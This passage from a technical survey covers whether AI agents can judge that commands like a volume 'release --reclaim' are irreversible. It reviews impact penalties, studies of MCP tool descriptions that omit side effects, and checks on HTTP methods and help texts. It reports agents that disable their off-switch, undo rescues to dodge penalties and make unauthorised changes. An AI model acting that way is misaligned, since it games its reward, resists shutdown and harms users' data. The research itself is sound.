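| No other host takes the volume in the meantime | reserve the volume, if the system allows it |

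On real systems, too, a command and its undo can have different requirements. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) point out in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* that attaching a volume to a running machine is no problem, while detaching it might be. Even a documented undo can fail, so testing both commands is better evidence than a clear sentence in a manual.

The cross-reference to `attach` also doesn't indicate which forms of `release` it applies to. If the curator records the pair for the whole command, the gateway will also approve `release --reclaim`. The POLAR paper warns of this kind of error, in which the relation for an irreversible effect is missing but a reassuring one remains. To avoid it, the curator has to treat `release --reclaim` as a separate tool.

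Once the curator has done that, the rule works well. The help text lists no command that restores a reclaimed volume, so the gateway blocks `--reclaim` without anyone having to work out what "return the space to the pool" means. An agent with a good reason to go ahead can create a way back by copying the volume's contents to another storage system and checking that the copy is readable.

For a test volume full of random numbers, all of that is wasted effort. The gateway would still require it, because the rule applies whether or not anyone will miss what is lost. Measures such as relative reachability are meant to account for that by estimating how much an action makes unreachable.

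## Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Relative reachability and several related measures from reinforcement learning give an action a higher score the more things it makes impossible or harder to do.

### Why the amount of loss matters

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a room as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also rule out the omelette the agent was asked to make.

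A penalty can handle both cases. The agent receives its reward as a number after each step, and the designers can subtract a penalty for the agent's impact on its surroundings:

```
total reward = task reward − β × impact
```

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain and the agent walks around the vase. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

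Designers also find it much easier to describe a task than to list everything the agent should leave alone. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that a general measure of impact can replace much of that list. Spilt paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. An action that harms so many goals probably harms the one the designers forgot to mention, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

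A score can also reflect how hard it is to undo an action. A volume that takes a minute to reattach and a set of bookings that takes a month to rebuild may both be recoverable, but the second loss is much larger.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start by measuring how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability of *y* from *x* is γ to the power *N*, where the discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.9, the current state has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. Where outcomes are uncertain, reachability is the expected value of γ to the power *N* under the best policy. If γ is 1, this is the probability of ever reaching *y*, regardless of the number of steps.

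Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

```
R(x; y)   = reachability of y from x
impact    = average over all states s of
            max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )
```

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The "max" means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach can't cancel out one that has become harder to reach.

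A simpler measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. They show where it fails with a grid world in which a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it to the right leaves it movable, but pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state can't be restored. Unreachability takes its maximum value in both cases, just as it does for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability is higher for the corner, because every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable.

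The direction of travel also matters, because an agent can erase a volume in one step but cannot restore it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines planners that score possible futures by their distance from a goal. It proves that if the distance between two states is the same in both directions, an irreversible outcome adds only a limited amount to the score, however long the episode is. A planner may then risk a permanent loss to avoid a longer but safe route.

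### Choosing what to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can't get back to states that include the sushi, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. *Can You Undo It?* describes a similar problem in a database. If an agent creates a table and somebody else adds a row to it, deleting the table makes the database look as it did at the start, but also deletes that person's row.

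The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can do best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

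Turner and colleagues introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. An immediate comparison misses delayed effects, such as the loss of a file moved to a trash folder that empties after 30 days. To include these effects, the agent has to simulate a period of doing nothing from both the state after its action and the state without it.

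Doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty when compared with doing nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) also discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind could then knock over a vase, the stepwise method penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty applies whether or not the agent then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it.

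In the experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided interference and offsetting and kept the box out of the corner, but only the box world showed the penalty preventing damage. In the sushi and vase worlds, an agent with no penalty already behaved well most of the time, so those worlds mainly tested whether a penalty caused new problems. The researchers also chose β separately for each penalty and world, using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see and that someone deploying an agent wouldn't have.

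### The three states of a `storectl` volume

Suppose that a `storectl` volume is attached to its host, released or erased, and that each command takes one step. Suppose also that the agent can erase a volume only while it is attached. With a discount of 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | To attached | To released | To erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Released | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
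| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.81 comes from two steps, since the agent has to attach a released volume before erasing it. No action leads out of the erased state.

The volume starts attached and would stay attached if the agent did nothing, so all three baselines give the first row. Plain `release` moves the volume to the second row, and `release --reclaim` moves it to the third. The loss for each state is its value in the first row minus its value in the new row, or zero if the difference is negative.

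| State to reach | Loss after `release` | Loss after `release --reclaim` |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Released | 0.9 − 1 is negative, so 0 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Erased | 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.9 − 1 is negative, so 0 |
| Average | 0.19 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.063 | 1.9 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.633 |

The score for `--reclaim` is ten times the score for plain `release`. The order of the two scores is informative, but the factor of ten depends on the discount. At 0.99 the factor would be a hundred, and with no discount plain `release` would score 0, because `attach` can reverse it in this simple model.

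### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how well the agent can achieve other goals, rather than how well it can reach states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. For goal *i*, Qi(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

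```
penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of | Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅) |
scale(s)      = sum over goals i of Qi(s, ∅)
AUP reward    = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
```

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ serves the same purpose as β. With one goal for each state, the method is close to relative reachability.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does so can achieve more of almost every goal than one that people have shut down. Counting gains in the `storectl` example would raise the two scores to about 0.097 and 0.667.

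Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. In the first four, the agent had to reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back. An agent without a penalty failed the first three. The full version of AUP passed all five, though it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of each world. A version that learned without a model and one that penalised only losses both disabled the off-switch.

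The auxiliary goals in these tests were random and unrelated to crates or vases. The standard setting used 30, but five were enough. This supports the idea that an agent that loses the means to achieve one goal usually loses the means to achieve others, at least in worlds this small.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a computer game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents trained without a penalty performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

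*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared AUP with PPO, a standard training method with no penalty for side effects, on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The task reward ignored patterns of green cells, so the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them.

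| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, but a cruder method caused fewer in two of them, although it earned less reward. That method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. The agent usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random, as one would expect given the problems with a starting-state baseline.

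The researchers used only one auxiliary goal, derived from a program that had learned to summarise the screen as a single number. They were surprised that a single goal worked and that four or eight gave poor results. In these comparisons, they tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase as they added levels, and the agent stopped moving when they set the penalty too high.

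### Agents built on language models

Recent work on language-model agents still addresses side effects but mostly calculates them differently. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty, but their scores can come from smaller language models that review each proposed action. *Can You Undo It?* cites relative reachability as a precedent but assigns tool calls to five declared classes instead of scoring them on a continuous scale.

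*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with what the agent did. The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but 12.8 per cent of those runs also included an unauthorised change. Without the ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, the figure falls to 4.1 per cent.

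This shows that side effects are common in ordinary office work, but the test measures whether an action was authorised, not whether it removed options. An unwanted comment on a ticket and the cancellation of a whole series of meetings both count as violations. Deleting the only copy of a file would not count if the user had authorised it.

### The states and goals that count

The most serious problem with these measures is that someone has to choose the list of states or goals. The three-state model of `storectl` omits the host's cache, so a release gets the same low score on an idle machine as on a busy database server. If the model has separate states for a volume with and without its latest writes, plain `release` on the busy server makes one state permanently unreachable, and its score rises from 0.063 to about 0.27.

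Counting every state equally also produces a strange scale. If there are many volumes, each either intact or erased, and no discount is applied, erasing one rules out half of all possible combinations, for a score of 0.5. Erasing a second brings the score to 0.75, and from the tenth onward each volume adds less than a thousandth. Relative reachability in its basic form therefore gives the same score of 0.5 whether the first volume the agent erases holds random numbers or a company's only customer records.

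Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from people. With AUP, the designers could include goals that depend on the customer records. Either change would help, but both require knowing what matters, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Random goals were enough in the grid worlds, but a random preference over the contents of a disk would presumably not favour customer records over random numbers. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects in terms of the agent's ability to do later tasks, but leaves the choice of those tasks for further research.

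The measure also depends on whose goals count. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that AUP measures the agent's own abilities, and proposes that the agent consider the prospects of others. An agent with only coding goals might have lost little when it deleted PocketOS's volume, but people at car rental counters could no longer do what they had planned.

### Discouraging useful change

A large impact can also be good, or be the whole purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues imagine penalizing a chemical plant's agent for the mass of its waste. The agent may then choose a process that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. If the same agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all impact would discourage the agent from using it.

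The standard answer is to tune the penalty so that the task reward can outweigh it, as with the omelette. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful penalties may be narrow. Designers who start with a high penalty and lower it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task by reaching its goal, because doing so ended every other opportunity.

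Another problem is that a gateway receives a proposed call but usually has no number for the value of the task. If an administrator has asked an agent to free disk space by erasing old test volumes, `--reclaim` is the right command and a score of 0.633 is expected. The gateway can't distinguish this from a mistake using the score alone.

### Needing a model of the command

To compute either penalty, an agent has to know what each action does. Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned reachability from experience and used a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if it had done nothing. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which they consider impractical for anything larger than a grid world. AUP doesn't need to cover every pair, but its agent still has to learn how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal. In the grid worlds, it first explored at random for 4,000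 episodes. The SafeLife agents could do serious damage during training.

An agent with an unfamiliar command has neither the experience nor the simulator, so it would have to fill in the reachability table from the help text. If it mistook `--reclaim` for a simple disconnection, it would calculate 0.063 for both commands, and the decimal places would make a wrong guess look precise.

### Putting the question to a manual

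The question behind the score is still useful without the numbers. Before running an unfamiliar command, an agent can ask what could no longer be done afterwards. It lists tasks that it or anyone else might plausibly want to do later, and uses the documentation to compare each one with what would be possible if nobody ran the command. For `storectl`, the answers might look like this:

| Later task | If nobody runs the command | After `release` | After `release --reclaim` |
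|---|---|---|---|
| Read the volume's data | possible | probably possible, after `attach` | probably impossible |
| Go back to an earlier snapshot | possible, if one exists | unknown | unknown |
| Keep the latest transactions | possible | unknown | probably impossible |
| Use the space for a new volume | impossible | probably impossible | possible |

The list draws attention to the people who might need the data. The last row also records what the command is for, which a search for damage alone would miss. Using the question this way is an inference from the research on penalties, because agents in the experiments with relative reachability and AUP worked from experience or simulators rather than manuals.

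The closest study tests whether language models notice that an action will remove an option. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) gave five models short puzzles in which the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can make a change impossible. In one puzzle, a dance needs a dragon's head that people often forget to load onto a van. The agent can go back and load it, but not if it has already looked at a photo that shows the head still on its stand. Looking at the photo first cuts the best chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent.

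In the 30 puzzles with a harmful record of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the record in only 4 per cent of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 per cent, GPT-6 Luna in 39 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 per cent. The last three understood the rule, and after a harmful read they mostly gave up the blocked change or tried it while acknowledging that it would fail. Haiku once worked out that acting at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and that one possible result of reading would make success impossible, but it read the record without comparing the two options.

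Adding one sentence to the rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, cut these three models' harmful reads by between a third and a half. Putting a similar reminder under every record was much more effective, cutting the rates to 3 per cent for Haiku, 6 per cent for Luna and 1 per cent for Sonnet. The reminder didn't identify the harmful record, and the models still read the records they needed in at least 95 per cent of attempts. The reminder didn't help GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

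This suggests asking an agent with tools about lost options at each command instead of once in its general instructions. Zhang proposes a similar idea as an untested hypothesis, and notes that hints about effects in function documentation made no measurable difference in CAREFUL-Bench. The puzzles were also easier to judge than a command in a manual in one respect, because they stated the rule that made reading harmful, whereas the help for `storectl` doesn't mention that the snapshots are lost.

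## Whether documentation is accurate and complete

Even a careful reader can misjudge a command if its documentation is false or incomplete. A check for one fault can miss the other. For example, the help for `storectl` contains no false statements but doesn't mention that `--reclaim` erases the snapshots.

The best measurements of inaccurate and incomplete documentation are for MCP tools, because many MCP servers have public source code that a program can compare with the tool descriptions. The evidence for web APIs and shell commands is less direct.

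### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They count as the "description" everything a model can see before it calls a tool: the name, the list of inputs and the explanatory text. A description is inconsistent with the code if either of these conditions holds:

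```
the actual function differs from the described function
or
at least one actual effect is missing from the described effects
```

Under the condition on effects, a description is inconsistent if it omits an effect, but not if it warns of one that never happens. This suits a gateway, because a missing warning can do much more harm than an unnecessary one.

An undeclared side effect is something a tool does in addition to its described job. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches local files by name. It has an undeclared side effect if it also indexes the whole disk (heavy use of resources), gives every user full access to the searched folder (a lasting change of state) or uploads the search to an outside server (a leak of data). If the tool deletes the file instead of finding it, they class this as the wrong function, so the side-effect category leaves out one of the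 most dangerous ways a description can be wrong.

Their checking program, DCIChecker, first collects the code behind each tool. It starts with the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code with the description twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If its answers differ, even if only about the type of inconsistency, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons given for each.

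Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 400 real tools that people had also checked, and found that the wording of the question made a large difference. The model found only 47 per cent of the inconsistencies when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked to look for an inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The full procedure found 97 per cent, and 96 per cent of its reports were correct. A gateway that uses a model to read documentation may have the same problem, and would probably miss fewer destructive commands if it asked what a command could destroy instead of whether it is safe.

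The figure of 97 per cent is too favourable because DCIChecker had already flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample, whereas in the full collection it flagged only about one in nine of the tools that had a description. People found five inconsistencies among the 200 sampled tools that it had passed. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found roughly 83 per cent of the total. This estimate is based on only five cases, so the true share could be quite different.

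### How often descriptions omit effects

DCIChecker found inconsistencies in 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93 per cent). Those tools came from 775 servers, 35 per cent of the total. Another 2,170 tools (11.3 per cent) had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realise where the description comes from. MCP's Python software kit can take it from a comment at the start of the function, so if the developer doesn't write one, agents see no description.

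The most common fault, found in 35.4 per cent of the inconsistent tools, was a description of something the code doesn't do. This often just wastes the agent's time, but sometimes the missing feature is a safeguard. The table lists some of the cases that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand.

| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submit an order to an exchange once the user has approved it | Submits the order without asking |
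| Run database queries safely | Runs any command and makes its changes permanent |
| Save generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Repeat a message | Also returns a secret key |
| Convert a PDF on the local machine | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

Careful reading would not have revealed the problem with the first tool. A reader who looked for evidence that it was safe to call would have found a false statement that the user would have to approve the call.

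Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8 per cent of the inconsistent tools. That is about 473 tools, or 2.5 per cent of the whole collection. Some of these effects are minor, such as leaving intermediate files on the disk.

The other 97.5 per cent of tools do not all have complete descriptions. More than a tenth of the collection has no description, and DCIChecker made no comparison for those tools. It also counted each inconsistent tool only once, under its main fault. The order and database tools in the table both make undeclared changes and lack the promised safeguard, so a count by main fault can leave out their side effects.

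A more serious limit is that DCIChecker compares the description only with the tool's own code. Suppose an MCP server offers a tool with the description "Delete a volume", whose code sends Railway's `volumeDelete` request. The description matches the code, but Railway also deletes the backups inside its own system, whose code DCIChecker doesn't collect. A description can also pass with no information about whether the data can be restored, because that isn't one of the tool's effects.

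Even a low rate matters to an agent that uses many tools. An undeclared side effect is the main fault in 2.8 per cent of the tools that have a description. An agent that used 20 of these tools, chosen at random, would have about a 43 per cent chance of meeting at least one such fault. But real agents usually get their tools in groups, and the faults are clustered. About 8 per cent of servers (183) account for 60 per cent of the inconsistent tools. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, two-thirds of those tools have the fault that is most common on their server. An operator who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault.

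Existing security scanners would have missed most of these problems. People confirmed 197 inconsistencies in the sample of 400, and the best of four scanners flagged 50 of them. The scanners look for vulnerabilities and malicious instructions, and a description that merely omits an effect contains neither.

### Faults in a larger collection of servers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers in several programming languages, but relied on a much weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to compare descriptions with code. They sorted the faults into 18 categories, including these:

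| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| Behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Described behaviour that doesn't exist | 572 |

The paper sometimes treats these cases as servers and sometimes as tools, so the share of tools they represent is unclear. If each case is a server, about 7 per cent of servers have undocumented side effects.

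The table's counts for side effects and return values aren't comparable, because almost every tool returns something, while only some have side effects that a description could omit. The counts therefore don't show that developers document side effects better than return values. Calculating how often descriptions omit side effects would require the number of tools that have them.

Misdescribing a parameter can be as dangerous as omitting an effect. If a parameter is documented as the list of files to keep, but the code deletes the files on that list, an agent would correctly understand that the tool deletes files and still delete the wrong ones.

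Researchers had already found such faults in software documentation outside MCP. Wang and colleagues draw on work by Aghajani and colleagues, who identified 162 types of documentation problem, including ambiguity and missing information.

Another part of the study may help explain why descriptions overclaim. Wang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of ten servers without changing the code, and measured how often GPT-4o mini chose each version. Clearly stating a tool's purpose raised the selection rate from 6.2 to 17.8 per cent. Complete information, which covers parameters and return values as well as side effects, raised it by only 5.9 percentage points. A developer who wants agents to choose a tool therefore gains more by stating its purpose clearly than by listing everything it does.

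### Annotations that come from a template

Descriptions are at least usually present. MCP's four annotation hints are less common than they first appear.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a copy of the official MCP registry from 27 July 2026 and asked every server with a remote address to list its tools, without calling any. The servers listed 98,291 tools. One publisher supplied 44,227 of them (45 per cent) and had filled in all four hints on every one. The table shows how much this publisher affects the results.

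| Share of tools | All publishers | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint filled in | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Not marked read-only, with the destructive hint filled in | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive, and not as read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

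The fourth row is the publisher's template. The percentages imply that about four in five of its tools have exactly this combination. The template may well be accurate, since a publisher with more than a thousand servers could offer mostly simple lookups. But if a program writes the same four values for thousands of tools, finding a value on one of them is no evidence that anyone considered that tool.

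The destructive hint is meaningful only for tools that can change something, yet 52.8 per cent of all tools are marked read-only and still give it a value. The figure falls to 26 per cent when the largest publisher is excluded. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what the tools' authors intended.

About 3 per cent of tools are marked as destructive, and this share hardly varies between publishers. It could be low because few tools destroy anything or because developers of destructive tools don't label them. Yao and colleagues estimate that most destructive tools have neither a label nor a confirmation step, which supports the second explanation at least in part, although their definition of "destructive" is broader than MCP's.

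The census can't show how many labels are true, because it recorded only what the servers declared. It also covers only about a quarter of the registry's 18,688 servers. About half had no remote address, and most of the other missing servers failed to connect. Servers without a remote address typically run on the user's own computer, so the census probably leaves out many of the tools that can delete a user's files.

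When hints are missing, a gateway that follows MCP's cautious defaults raises false alarms rather than overlooking destructive tools. It would have to treat nearly half of the tools from publishers other than the largest as destructive.

### HTTP methods in API documentation

Studies that count violations of the usual design rules for web APIs often don't separate a GET request that deletes a record from a search sent by POST. Both break the rules, but the GET request is far more dangerous.

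*RESTRuler* (Bogner, Kotstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks API documentation against 14 such rules, provided the documentation is in OpenAPI, a standard format that programs can read. The researchers ran it on 2,331 public OpenAPI files. It completed its analysis of 2,300 and reported 169,061 violations, mostly for problems such as missing content types and the spelling of addresses.

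One of the 14 rules is that developers must use GET to retrieve information. RESTRuler checks this only by the form of the documentation. It reports a GET request if the documentation gives the request a body or doesn't list a normal successful response. A GET request that deletes a customer's record would pass if its entry had the right form, so a gateway can't rely on this check to tell whether a request is read-only.

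This matters for the results of *REST in Pieces* (Di Meglio, Pontillo and Starace, 2025), which used RESTRuler on 40 web applications by third-year students at the University of Naples Federico II. The paper summarises the 33 applications that broke this GET rule as misusing HTTP methods, but the result does not show that 33 students wrote GET requests that change data. The researchers also generated the OpenAPI files from the students' code with other programs, so the generator, rather than the student, may have left out a response.

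Another RESTRuler rule comes closer to the dangerous case. It forbids "tunnelling", the use of GET or POST for an operation that should have a different method, such as a deletion. RESTRuler predicts the right method from the operation's description, then compares it with the documented method. Only 4 of the 40 student applications broke this rule. In the public files, about 440 reports (0.26 per cent) were of tunnelling. Bogner and colleagues checked 86 of these by hand and found 58 correct.

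API experts also invented violations that were meant to be hard to detect, and RESTRuler found only 6 of the 13 that involved tunnelling. In the seven it missed, the evidence was in the parameters or the body of the request rather than in the descriptive text. This supports the advice to read every parameter as well as the summary. A more basic limit is that RESTRuler compares one part of the documentation with another, so it can't detect a GET that is documented as "retrieve the report" but also deletes the report. The count of 440 also doesn't separate GET from POST, so the number of dangerous cases could be much smaller.

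Even harmless departures from API design rules make documentation harder to understand. In *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability*, Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff (2023) asked 105 people questions about short API descriptions that either followed or broke a rule. For 11 of the 12 rules, people did significantly worse with the version that broke it. The version that broke the GET rule used POST for a search.

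Neumann, Laranjeiro and Bernardino (2018) report more reassuring results for large public services in *An Analysis of Public REST Web Service APIs*. In 2017 they read the official documentation of 500 APIs from the 4,000 most popular websites and found that developers mostly chose the correct HTTP methods. In 12.2 per cent of the APIs, the address named the operation, as in `/createfolder`, which breaks a design rule but gives a reader more information than the method alone.

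Neumann and colleagues also recorded how hard it was to get the documentation. Of the 681 sites that offered an API, 3.1 per cent had no documentation, 4.7 per cent required an account to read it and 2.5 per cent required an application for access. An agent that encounters one of these services may have only the name and method of a call to judge by. The data are now nine years old, however, and the researchers did not test whether any service behaved as documented.

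### POST requests that also work as GET

In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) used a program that visited 10,000 popular live websites in a real browser and recorded the POST requests that the pages sent. The program then resent the same data by GET, in the address instead of the body, and compared the responses. As a control, it also sent a GET without the data, since a page that ignores its input would give the same response every time.

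On 407 sites, at least one request got an equivalent response when resent as a GET, while the control didn't. That is 4.1 per cent of all sites, but 14.9 per cent of the 2,734 sites where the program had a request it could convert and resend. People checked 30 of the positive results and agreed with all of them.

The cause is often in the software that developers build on. Some web frameworks combine the inputs from a request's address and body into a single collection. Unless the developer restricts which request methods are allowed, the same code may then run whether the inputs arrived in the address or the body.

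The study shows that a server may accept methods other than the one in its documentation, but not how many deletions are possible by GET. An equivalent response doesn't prove that a GET changed anything, and nearly a third of the affected requests appeared to be searches or filters, for which either method is harmless. The program also avoided potentially destructive actions and never logged in, so it skipped the requests most likely to cause damage.

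Golinelli and colleagues found some evidence that developers hadn't expected this. Many sites include a secret token in their forms to show that a request came from the site's own page. The researchers tested 115 requests that contained what looked like such a token. For seven of them, on two sites, the server rejected an invalid token sent by POST but accepted it when sent by GET. The developers had apparently protected these operations only for POST, the method they expected.

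A gateway that allows every GET has the same weakness. An agent could use GET for an operation that the documentation lists only under POST, and the gateway would let it through. Allowing GET only where the documentation lists it would prevent this, although a documented GET can still change data. None of these studies counts GET requests that change state behind a login, which would be the most useful figure for a gateway's designers.

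### Options missing from help texts

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) provides evidence on whether help texts for shell commands list all the options that the programs accept. The study tests a tool that checks a command before an agent runs it. The tool checks whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether each option appears in the program's help text or manual page.

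The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from tldr, a collection of short command guides that people write and edit. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by introducing errors, such as a misspelt program name or an invented option. The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 198 of the valid ones, or 10 per cent.

All 198 false alarms occurred because the program accepted an option that the checker had failed to extract from the help. Althoubi attributes this to the quality of the help texts but acknowledges that a better method of extracting options would close the gaps. Some of the options were therefore probably missing from the help, while others were there in a form that the checker didn't recognise. The study doesn't separate the two, so 10 per cent is not an estimate of how often help texts are incomplete. The false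 alarms affected 95 of the 482 programs, with no more than eight commands for any one program. For another 9 per cent of programs, the checker extracted no options and let their options through unchecked.

The test could not have revealed the opposite problem, an undocumented option that works, because it counted any invented option absent from the help and manual as an error, even if the program would have accepted it.

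More importantly, the test checks only whether an option exists, not what it does. `storectl volume release --reclaim` would pass because `--reclaim` is in the help text. Althoubi says clearly that the checker can't catch a valid command with a harmful effect. Omitting an option from the help is also usually less dangerous than omitting an effect, because an agent that relies on the help won't normally use an unlisted option but may well use a listed one whose worst effect is left out.

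### False reassurance and silence

Most of the faults these studies found would lead to a failed task or a false alarm. An agent will probably notice if it calls a tool for a feature the tool doesn't have. A gateway may block a harmless action because a search is sent by POST, an option is missing from the help, or a tool has no annotations, which is annoying but leaves the data intact.

False reassurance is much more dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to stop checking. For example, the order tool's description falsely says that the tool will ask for approval. Without that claim, an agent or its gateway might have asked the user. The same applies to a deletion labeled read-only.

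This suggests that a gateway should treat warnings and reassurances differently. It can act on a warning without further evidence, since a false one only wastes some time. A claim that a tool is read-only needs other evidence, such as the tool's permissions or a trial run.

Documentation omits risks more often than it wrongly describes a command as safe, but the danger of an omission depends on how easily a reader notices it. A blank description is obviously incomplete, so a gateway can treat the tool as unknown. Railway's API page was harder to judge because its clear warning about the volume could easily give the impression that nothing else, such as the backups, was at risk.

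Documentation that describes some of a command's effects but omits others is the hardest kind of gap to measure, because researchers would need to know everything the command does, including its effects inside services whose code they can't see. The measured rate of undeclared effects in MCP tools is therefore probably too low for tools that only pass requests to another company's system.

The help for `storectl` would be a difficult case for the same reason. Given the storage system's code, a program like DCIChecker could find the instruction that erases the snapshots and report that the help text doesn't mention it. Given only `storectl`'s code, it would find only a request to reclaim a volume and would probably report no inconsistency. It would be even less likely to detect the problem with plain `release`, because no line of code discards the waiting writes.

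## Whether reversibility belongs to the command or to its circumstances

Whether a command is reversible can depend on the state of the system it runs on, so even perfect documentation may not settle the question. If the help for `storectl volume release` were corrected to list every effect, including the waiting writes that `release` loses and the snapshots that `--reclaim` erases, an agent that read it would still not know whether this particular host had any writes waiting.

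### The case for one class per action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat reversibility as a fixed property of an action. They study agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task, so the agent has to undo part of its work. They assign each action to one of four classes: it changes nothing, it has an exact inverse, it has no inverse but allows an acceptable repair, or it allows no practical repair. The share of a task's tools in the first two classes is therefore a "structural property" of the task, which the operator knows before the agent starts.

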